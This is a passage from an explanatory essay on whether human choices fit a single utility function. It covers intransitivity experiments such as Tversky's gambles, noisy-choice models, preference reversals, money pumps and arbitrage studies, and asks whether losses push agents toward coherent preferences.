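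The bandit experiments are harder to describe with one utility function, even if it has more inputs. In the eleven-country study, people usually chose a symbol that was likely to pay a small prize over one that was worth more on average. The two symbols had the same status on the screen, and a point was worth the same amount of money whichever symbol it came from. The odd choice resulted only from which symbols had appeared together earlier.

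A defender could still write a utility function that assigns extra value to points from a symbol that used to beat its partner. But it is hardly rational to care about that difference, and doing so makes people lose points they are trying to win. People's estimates also suggest a mistake rather than an unusual taste. In Molinaro and Collins's experiment, participants thought the symbol they preferred gave more points than an equally good one. If they had just liked it for its history, they would have had no reason to misjudge how many points it gave.

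This suggests a better defence, that people have one utility function for points but false beliefs about which symbols give more of them. Someone who thinks a symbol gives more points has good reason to choose it. Anyone who makes this defence keeps the single utility function but accepts the main point of the argument from local learning, because the false beliefs came from learning about the symbols in separate groups. The defence is also less convincing for the eleven-country study, where people would have had to misjudge a tenfold difference between payoffs they had seen on screen many times.

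### One learner that remembers contexts

Even if no utility function on the options fits a person's choices, she need not have several separate systems. In a theory by Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, a single learner remembers how often each option was acceptable in each past context. When she sees a new set of options, she recalls contexts with similar options and gives them more weight. If an option was equally common in every context, its desirability is

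D(x) = sum over contexts c of P(x was acceptable in c) × P(c comes to mind)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has accepted coffee at 90% of breakfasts and 20% of dinners. If someone offers her coffee, tea or orange juice, she thinks of breakfast with a probability of 0.9 and of dinner with a probability of 0.1. Coffee then scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83. If someone offers her coffee, wine or water instead, the two probabilities swap and coffee scores 0.27.

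Coffee has two values here, but both come from one rule and one set of memories. The theory is also much less flexible than a table with a separate value for every option in every context, because an observer could count her past choices and check which options appeared together. Srivastava and Schrater use the theory to reproduce the main ways other options are known to affect choice, and they work out which histories of choice an ordinary utility function can still describe.

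### Noisy choices

Another way to defend a single utility function is to keep the original outcomes and treat apparent cycles as noise. People often answer differently when they face the same choice twice, so one cycle could be an accident. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that researchers most often use to infer human preferences for AI systems. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to

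e^(β × expected utility of c)

This is the choice formula from the bandit experiments, extended to any number of options. A person who follows it may sometimes choose in a cycle, but over many trials she chooses the better of two options more than half the time. So if she usually chooses A over B and B over C, she must usually choose A over C. Psychologists call this condition weak stochastic transitivity.

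But a person can violate the condition even if her preferences are transitive at every moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic who meets a student three times a week. Each time, the student suggests two places and she picks one. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 of 30 cases. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her location is a hidden input, and the cycle disappears once the student knows it.

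Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition. They allow a person's ranking to change from one moment to the next, but require it to be transitive each time. If she prefers x to y with probability P(x,y) and y to z with probability P(y,z), she must hold both preferences at once with a probability of at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1. Whenever she does, she also prefers x to z. This gives the triangle inequality:

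P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

The academic's choices just satisfy it, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time looks more consistent but violates it, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. However, the test doesn't account for mistakes, and a colleague who always ranked A above B and B above C but sometimes said the wrong thing could produce the same percentages.

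Differences between people can also look like inconsistency. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) analyses the choices of 31 people among 17 snacks. Their pooled choices among fruit snacks, M&M's and KitKat violate weak stochastic transitivity. Three people with different but transitive rankings are enough to produce such a violation, so pooled choices are poor evidence about any individual.

Neither random mistakes nor changing rankings explain the bandit results well. Random mistakes should push choices towards 50%, but people in the eleven-country study chose the symbol worth fewer points 67% of the time, so they would need a systematic reason to favour it.

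### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce genuine intransitivity in 1969. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the chances of winning a and e differ by 4/24, which is hard to ignore, so the same people might prefer e to a.

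Tversky first screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Each then faced all ten pairs 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Tversky concluded that five of the eight had significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. With their correction, only one violation of transitivity remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequalities. Six of the eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one student did so significantly, even though Tversky had selected all eight because they seemed likely to be intransitive.

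Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles: a modern version of Tversky's, one with equal average payoffs, and one with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Of the 54 sets of results, 23 satisfied every inequality, and only two, both from the same student, violated them significantly. Chance alone should produce up to two or three significant results in 54 tests at the 5% level.

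To check that their test could detect intransitivity, they simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities broke the inequalities in random ways. The test detected 77% of them. But random patterns may be easier to detect than the pattern Tversky predicted. The student described above broke six of the 20 inequalities, yet the test gave a p-value of 0.34.

### A model with two numbers

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, came to a different conclusion about the same student. In their main model, a person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. If two gambles are d steps apart in Tversky's list, the probability of choosing the larger prize is

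P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₀ + a₁d)))

For this student, the best estimates are a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98. The table compares the model with the average of the student's choices at each distance.

| Steps apart | Chose the larger prize | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

The intransitive model is simpler in this case, because it describes the ten pairs quite well with two numbers. A noisy utility function with a separate value for each gamble would need four, since only the differences between the five values matter. It also could not reproduce the switch from larger prizes to better chances.

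Ranyard and colleagues compared models with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, averaging each model's predictions over all its possible parameter values. For this student, their model predicted the data roughly 14,000 times better than the model in which transitive rankings change over time. This may overstate the case against transitivity, because the model of changing rankings allows any mixture of 120 rankings and so spreads its probability over many possible patterns of choice. A more specific transitive theory, such as one in which only the person's risk aversion varies, might do better.

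Ranyard and colleagues analysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in total. For 35% of them, there was strong support for a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity, and for 23% the supported model also violated the triangle inequalities. Both percentages include 26 people whom the original researchers screened out and whose data are missing.

The most convincing result comes from four of the experiments, where Ranyard and colleagues could use a separate set of each person's choices to predict who would be intransitive. An intransitive model fit best for 19 of the 29 people they expected to be intransitive, but for only 4 of the 31 others with data. The predictions were much less successful in the data from Regenwetter and colleagues, where they were right for two of six people.

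Other researchers still doubt that intransitive people are common. *Risky Decision Making*, a 2016 experiment that allowed for response errors and changing preferences, found very few, if any, truly intransitive participants. The dispute is mostly about a minority of people and a set of gambles designed to mislead them, and it concerns cycles within one context rather than conflicts between contexts.

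### Evidence beyond choices

More choices of the same kind may not settle this question. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) shows that a theory of intransitive preferences with no further restrictions can fit any choice probabilities by setting the strength of each preference equal to the observed probability. Such a theory can be as empty as a utility function with unlimited inputs. If the theory requires, roughly, that people choose an option more often when it improves, it makes the same predictions as a certain kind of transitive model with noisy choice. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using other data, such as decision times.

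*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish preferences from mistakes. People decide faster when they have a strong preference, so mistakes tend to be slow. Suppose someone chooses A over B more often than B over A, and that this remains true if we count only decisions made within one second, two seconds, or any other time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she must then prefer A to B on average, provided that noise favours neither option and stronger preferences produce faster decisions.

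They applied the method to two earlier experiments, looking for loops of options in which it could identify every preference. On average, a person's preferences were intransitive in 19% of these loops in the experiment with 60 people, and in 14% in the one with 30. They argue that no transitive model with noise can explain these cases.

The proof assumes that we know the exact choice probabilities and decision times, but each experiment provides only a sample. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. The same participant also chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials, which completes the cycle. That 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and someone with no preference would have about a one in four chance of choosing that option at least 12 times. The decision times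 add some evidence, but not enough to remove all doubt about a single case. The smaller experiment is also one of the five that Ranyard and colleagues analysed, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

Noise can also explain some apparent failures of procedural invariance. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer the safer of two gambles. If people choose their preferred gamble 90% of the time, 58% of choices will favour the safer one. If pricing is noisier, and people give their preferred gamble the higher price only 60% of the time, 52% of pairs of prices will favour the safer one. Choices and prices then favour the safer gamble at different rates, even though each person's preference has stayed the same.

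In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) calculated how much choices and valuations could differ if preferences were stable, and compared these limits with the results of 747 experiments. The differences were compatible with stable preferences in 80–90% of the experiments. But in the experiments that recorded both choices and valuations for the same people, a more powerful test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. That test also assumes that noise and the differences between people follow normal distributions, so the rejections could be due to this assumption being wrong. People were not generally more cautious in choices than in valuations, contrary to what earlier researchers had believed.

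### Keeping both explanations testable

Whoever proposes an extra input should specify it, and how to measure it, before seeing the choices it is supposed to explain. If the shopper won't drive to a second car dealer because she hates showrooms, she should also be willing to pay to avoid showrooms at other times. Likewise, anyone who says that she has one rule for groceries and another for cars should say in advance which rule she will use to buy a $2,000 sofa.

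A good explanation should also predict new combinations. A table with one value for each symbol in a bandit experiment can describe a person's choices among those symbols, even if the values are distorted. But if an experimenter teaches her a new pair of symbols, the table has no entries for them. Range normalisation predicts how she will value each new symbol from the pair's payoffs and a weight estimated from her earlier choices. Similarly, Ranyard and colleagues used one set of choices to predict who would be intransitive in another.

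If two explanations predict equally well, we have reason to prefer the one with fewer adjustable numbers. That may be the single utility function, as with the hungry bird, or a model with no utility function on the options, as with Tversky's student. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simpler models does not rule out even the idea that people try to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Someone who maximises u makes the same choices as someone who minimises −u, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. We reject the minimising description because of other things we know about people, which supports Sen's view that interpreting choices requires outside evidence about aims.

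It is similarly hard to tell several systems from one function. Habits and plans, modules for different needs, or shards could all produce choices that fit a single large function, if its inputs include everything that activates each system and the rule that combines them. An experimenter can still learn something by changing one part and checking what else changes. Suppose an adviser convinces a household that it could easily afford a $1,000 loss, but uses only car repairs as examples. If one attitude to losing money governs all the household's insurance choices, it should become more willing to accept a high deductible on its home insurance too. If it has a separate rule for each policy, it may change only its car insurance.

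## What happens when inconsistent choices cost money

A household that follows conflicting rules for its car and home insurance can pay more than it needs to for its protection. If inconsistency is costly, people should notice and learn to avoid it, and the conflicts that local learning creates should not last. Economists have tested this prediction mainly with preference reversals, in which a person chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other.

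### A money pump with two gambles

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary gambles like these.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | 99% | $4 | Lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | Lose $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. They had chosen the safer gamble about half the time. Yet 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer gamble. On average, they priced the safer gambles 7 cents below their average payoff and the long shots $3.56 above it.

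Someone whose prices followed these averages would ask $3.88 for the safer gamble in the table and $7.50 for the long shot. If she prefers to play the safer gamble, a trader can exploit her in three steps:

1. The trader sells her the long shot for $7.50, which is what she says it is worth.
2. The trader offers her the safer gamble in exchange, and she accepts because she prefers it.
3. The trader buys the safer gamble from her for $3.88, the price she named.

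She now has no gamble and $3.62 less than before. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to a person with inconsistent preferences but together leave her worse off. If she never changes her mind, the trader can repeat the trades until she runs out of money.

The pump assumes that she would pay as much for a gamble as she would ask for it. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, 66 students instead named the most they would pay, and their prices for long shots averaged 4 cents below the average payoff. If she also offered 4 cents below the average payoff, the trader could sell her the long shot for only $3.90 and would gain 2 cents a round. The comparison is rough because the second experiment used different gambles, but it suggests that reluctance to buy can protect people from their own inconsistent prices.

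In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money, and 11 made some reversals. The experimenter interviewed these 11 and pointed out the inconsistency. Six changed one or more answers after a little persuasion, three did so only after the experimenter explained the money pump, and two refused to change anything. One participant admitted to using different models for choosing and pricing, but said, "in terms of just betting, they're sound enough. I wouldn't change them."

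### Looking for people who lose money

Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles that mentioned transitivity or intransitivity together with money pumps or "Dutch books" (sets of bets that guarantee a loss). They checked the titles and abstracts, then read in full any article that seemed to test the risk of exploitation. None described anyone being repeatedly exploited through intransitive choices among three or more options. But they do not report how many of these studies tried to exploit anyone, so the lack of cases may mean that people are hard to exploit this way or that few experimenters tried.

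Arkes and colleagues searched for "preference reversal" and "procedural invariance" and found 1,036 articles, of which only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost anything by it. Another 200 publications on the independence of irrelevant alternatives included no evidence of actual losses. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents named ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one new study among them deserved a closer look. Its participants bet as if two events together were more probable than one of them alone, but the bets were hypothetical.

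Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to measure, or may have found none and been unable to publish the result. Other experiments, which their searches did not find, do show losses. In bandit tests, for example, people lost points when they compared symbols from different pairs. But in an experiment by Nathan Berg and colleagues with more than 800 participants, those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who did not, even after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk.

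### Four experiments with arbitrage

In the four studies that measured costs, the experimenters used arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices by trading. Whenever a participant's choice conflicted with her prices, they took money from her through a series of trades like the one above.

Most participants quickly learned to stop reversing their preferences. Arkes and colleagues report that in a study by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990), the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two such transactions. In a group with no limit on transactions, it fell from 55 to 1 after three. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of arbitrage, and was below 5% after the ninth. In a study by Cherry and Shogren (2007), all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after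 three rounds.

The oldest of the four, by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985), had a different result. Reversals were already fairly rare, and arbitrage did not make them less frequent, but it reduced their average cost by 39%. A person can lose less without becoming consistent, because the trader's profit is the difference between that person's two prices. If the woman in the example lowered her price for the long shot from $7.50 to $6.09, she would still reverse her preference but would lose $2.21 instead of $3.62.

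### Does the lesson spread?

Participants in these experiments had lost money on the choices they corrected. The argument from local learning predicts this, since feedback corrects learners on the choices they face. The harder test is whether participants also become more consistent in choices where nobody exploits them.

*Valuing Pathogenic Risk*, by Shogren, Stamland and colleagues, describes an experiment by Cherry and colleagues in which participants faced two sets of gambles on a computer for 15 rounds. One set represented a market, where arbitrage began after the fifth round. The other set never involved arbitrage and, depending on the version of the experiment, consisted of gambles for real money, gambles for imaginary money, or imaginary gambles on experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. A comparison group had no arbitrage in either set.

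The comparison group kept reversing about a third of the time through all 15 rounds, so practice alone did not help. In the groups with arbitrage, reversals also declined in the gambles without it, to about 20% after 11 rounds and 10% after 15. The effect was strong for imaginary money and weaker for experiences of nature. Consistency can therefore spread from one setting to another, as habits sometimes do between games. A strict version of local learning, in which each setting needs its own feedback, cannot explain this.

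But participants faced both sets of gambles in the same session and had to give the same kinds of answers for each. The result does not show whether a participant would go home and make her choices of insurance deductibles consistent. The weaker effect for experiences of nature suggests that the lesson carries over less as the new choices become less like the old ones.

It is also unclear what participants learned. They could have stopped the losses by changing either their choices or their prices. Cherry and colleagues found that people kept choosing as before and lowered their prices for the riskier gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation of reversals may account for this. They think people price a gamble by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards too little for the chance of losing. Someone who starts from a $16 prize and settles on a price of $7.50 has probably made a mistake,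 and arbitrage gives her a reason to correct it.

But she could instead have learned a simpler rule, such as "don't ask so much for long shots". This would prevent the usual reversals without teaching her to make her choices consistent in general. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, mention a result that fits this possibility. Cherry and Shogren found that arbitrage also tended to lower people's later prices for unlikely prizes in tasks that did not involve preference reversals. Someone who applied the rule too widely might even make the opposite mistake. In a study by Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer (2009), market experience eliminated the usual reversals but made people more likely to choose the long shot and put a higher price on the safer gamble. Braga and colleagues attribute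 this to a feature of their procedure, so their result is weak evidence about what people learn in general.

Cherry and Shogren's participants also learned from hypothetical money pumps, without losing money. This result and the 1971 interviews suggest that an explanation can sometimes teach people what they would otherwise learn by losing money. A person who understands why a trade would hurt her may also be better at recognising the same problem elsewhere.

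### Markets without arbitrage

Loomes and colleagues doubt that arbitrage experiments reveal much about ordinary markets. Professional traders exploit inconsistent prices, but a shopper rarely meets a trader who openly exploits her own inconsistencies within minutes. The researchers think that transparent money pumps usually occur only in confidence tricks, and that people avoid these with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers.

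They therefore tested 175 students, who traded in groups of five or seven in repeated auctions without arbitrage. The safer gamble gave an 81% chance of £4, and the long shot gave a 19% chance of £18. After each of an auction's six rounds, the students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two gambles. The table shows how many students' choices conflicted with their prices.

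| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the safer gamble, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: chose the long shot, priced the safer gamble higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the safer gamble, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose the long shot, priced the safer gamble higher | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both kinds of auction. Each student chose only once, so the changes between rounds come entirely from prices, and we don't know whether repeated choices would have changed too.

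The same auctions did reduce another inconsistency. People usually ask more for a gamble than they would pay for it, and the average gap for the long shot fell from £1.46 in the first round to £0.53 in the sixth. Loomes and colleagues suggest that some of the gap comes from misplaced bargaining, which people give up once they understand how the auction works. Someone who asks £5 for a gamble she would sell for £3 misses a sale when the market price is £4, and she can see that she missed it. But nothing in the auction reminds her that she would rather play the other gamble. This closely fits the third step of the argument from local learning, because she never considers the two conflicting judgements together.

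James Cox and David Grether found in 1996 that reversals became much less common over five repetitions of an auction. Loomes and colleagues suspect that people in that experiment were partly copying the market price. The auction set that price near the lowest asking price, so copying it would have pulled most asking prices down. The effect would have been strongest for long shots, where people are less sure what to ask. In the 2007 experiment, the market price came from the middle of the group's asking prices, which removed this pull.

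Some kinds of market experience do seem to reduce inconsistency. In *The Market*, List and Millimet report a field experiment with more than 800 participants in which trading experience made preferences more consistent. A market may therefore correct one inconsistency but not another, depending on which mistakes it reveals.

Many everyday losses are invisible in this sense. The shopper who makes the drive for cheaper groceries but not for a cheaper car gives up $290, even though no trader exploits her. The loss doesn't appear on any bill because it is a saving she never made.

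### Checking for conflicts in advance

A careful person might try to find her inconsistencies before they cost her anything. Arkes and colleagues argue that this would take too long. To compare every pair among n beliefs, she would have to make

n(n − 1)/2

comparisons. In their example, a person knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each, which makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, she would need about 156 eight-hour days.

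Even this would not be enough, because beliefs can be consistent in pairs and still conflict as a group. Suppose she believes that a shop opens only on weekdays, that she will visit it when it is open, and that her visit will be on Saturday. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. The most direct way to check a group of beliefs is to try every combination of true and false, and n beliefs have 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty beliefs form only 190 pairs but have more than a million combinations, and 30 beliefs have more than a billion. Shortcuts often exist, but Arkes and colleagues cite a proof that checking networks of probabilistic beliefs is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large network.

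This argument is weaker for preferences. If a person strictly prefers one option in every pair, any cycle in her preferences contains a cycle of three options, so she only has to check sets of three. With 20 options, there are 1,140 of these. She could also rule out cycles without checking by storing one number for each option and always choosing the option with the higher number. The amount of computation required therefore doesn't by itself explain why people have conflicting preferences. With local learning, preferences can conflict because the numbers a person stores depend on where she learned them.

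She could also wait for conflicts to arise and repair only those. Most pairs of beliefs never matter to the same decision, so this would save nearly all the work. Arkes and colleagues reply that she would first have to check which beliefs are relevant, and would need a rule for when to stop checking. This is a good objection if people search for conflicts, but someone who waits for a loss does not have to search. In the arbitrage experiments, the trades exposed each conflict, and participants only had to react.

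People have to notice a conflict between their choices before they can repair it. Bayle and colleagues, who replicated earlier work on the rules of rational choice, suggest that people may fail to notice violations of the more demanding rules even when prompted. A repair can also cause a new conflict. For example, someone might lower her price for a long shot from $7.50 to $3.80 so that it falls below her price for the safer gamble. If she prefers the long shot to a third gamble that she prices at $5, she now has a new reversal, because she prefers the gamble she prices lower.

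People sometimes compare contexts without first suffering a loss. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* proposes that when people state a price, they think of outside standards such as the market price of similar goods. The prices they state would then depend less on the other options present than their choices do. If so, a shared measure such as money can connect contexts that a person would otherwise treat separately.

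### Do losses push agents towards coherence?

Some theorists use money pumps to argue that an agent whose preferences do not fit a utility function will sometimes give up something it values for nothing. They conclude that a capable agent will notice this and revise its preferences until they fit one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend the rules behind expected utility theory, including transitivity. This claim is about what rationality requires, and it could be true even if few agents ever learned to follow these rules.

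Critics object that an agent with inconsistent preferences has no single standard for judging whether a series of trades left her worse off. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with C, pays a cent to exchange it for B, then exchanges B for A and A for C. She is worse off than when she started, because she has C again and one cent less, but she preferred each new position to the one before. The critics ask why the comparison between start and finish should outweigh the other three.

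One answer is that she prefers having C and the cent to having C without it, and this preference is as much her own as the others. Three improvements in a row add up to an overall improvement only if her preferences are transitive, which they are not. She can therefore recognise the result as a loss by her own standard. The answer is even stronger for the shopper, who values both time and money in every shop, because her two decisions cost her $290 and save her no time.

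But she can know that she has lost something without knowing which preference to change. The person with the cycle could reverse any one of her three preferences, and each change would produce a different transitive ranking. The money pump gives her no reason to pick one over another. In the gambling experiments, there was a reason to change the prices, because $7.50 looked too high next to an average payoff of $3.94. Someone choosing between careers or friends may have no similar guide.

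She could also avoid the loss and keep all three preferences. After one round of trades, she could refuse to trade again. Or she could decide in advance where she wants to end up and refuse any trade that doesn't fit the plan, even if she would prefer to make it at the time. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson argues against it, but it is a plausible description of behaviour, since people often keep to a plan despite a passing preference. The rule of ignoring unsolicited offers works similarly, though it also makes people miss some good offers.

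Pressure can also come from outside. A business that keeps losing money will close, even if its owner does not mind the losses, and natural selection removes animals that leave too few offspring. These pressures favour choices that earn money or leave offspring, and such choices are not always coherent. In the foraging models discussed earlier, a bird that maximises its chance of surviving the winter may choose in a cycle.

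Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, describe a customer with a long catalogue and little time, who looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. She prefers item a to item b, and b to item c. If the catalogue begins with c and ends with b, she takes b, even though a is somewhere in the middle. If the same items are reordered so that a is first and c is last, she takes a. Her choices from the same set of items are inconsistent, but her rule may still serve her well.

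Suppose each item is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to her, and looking at one takes $10 worth of her time.

| Items she looks at | Average value of the best | Cost of looking | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $10 | $40 |
| 2 | $67 | $20 | $47 |
| 3 | $75 | $30 | $45 |
| 100 | $99 | $1,000 | −$901 |

Among rules that fix the number of items in advance, looking at two is best. If she looked at all 100, her choices would no longer depend on the order of the pages, but she would lose far more than she gained.

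Her rule costs her more if the seller knows it and puts the two most overpriced items at the ends. Lichtenstein and Slovic made a similar point about the students who priced gambles by rough approximation. Such methods save effort and may cost little, as long as nobody sets up the choices to exploit them.
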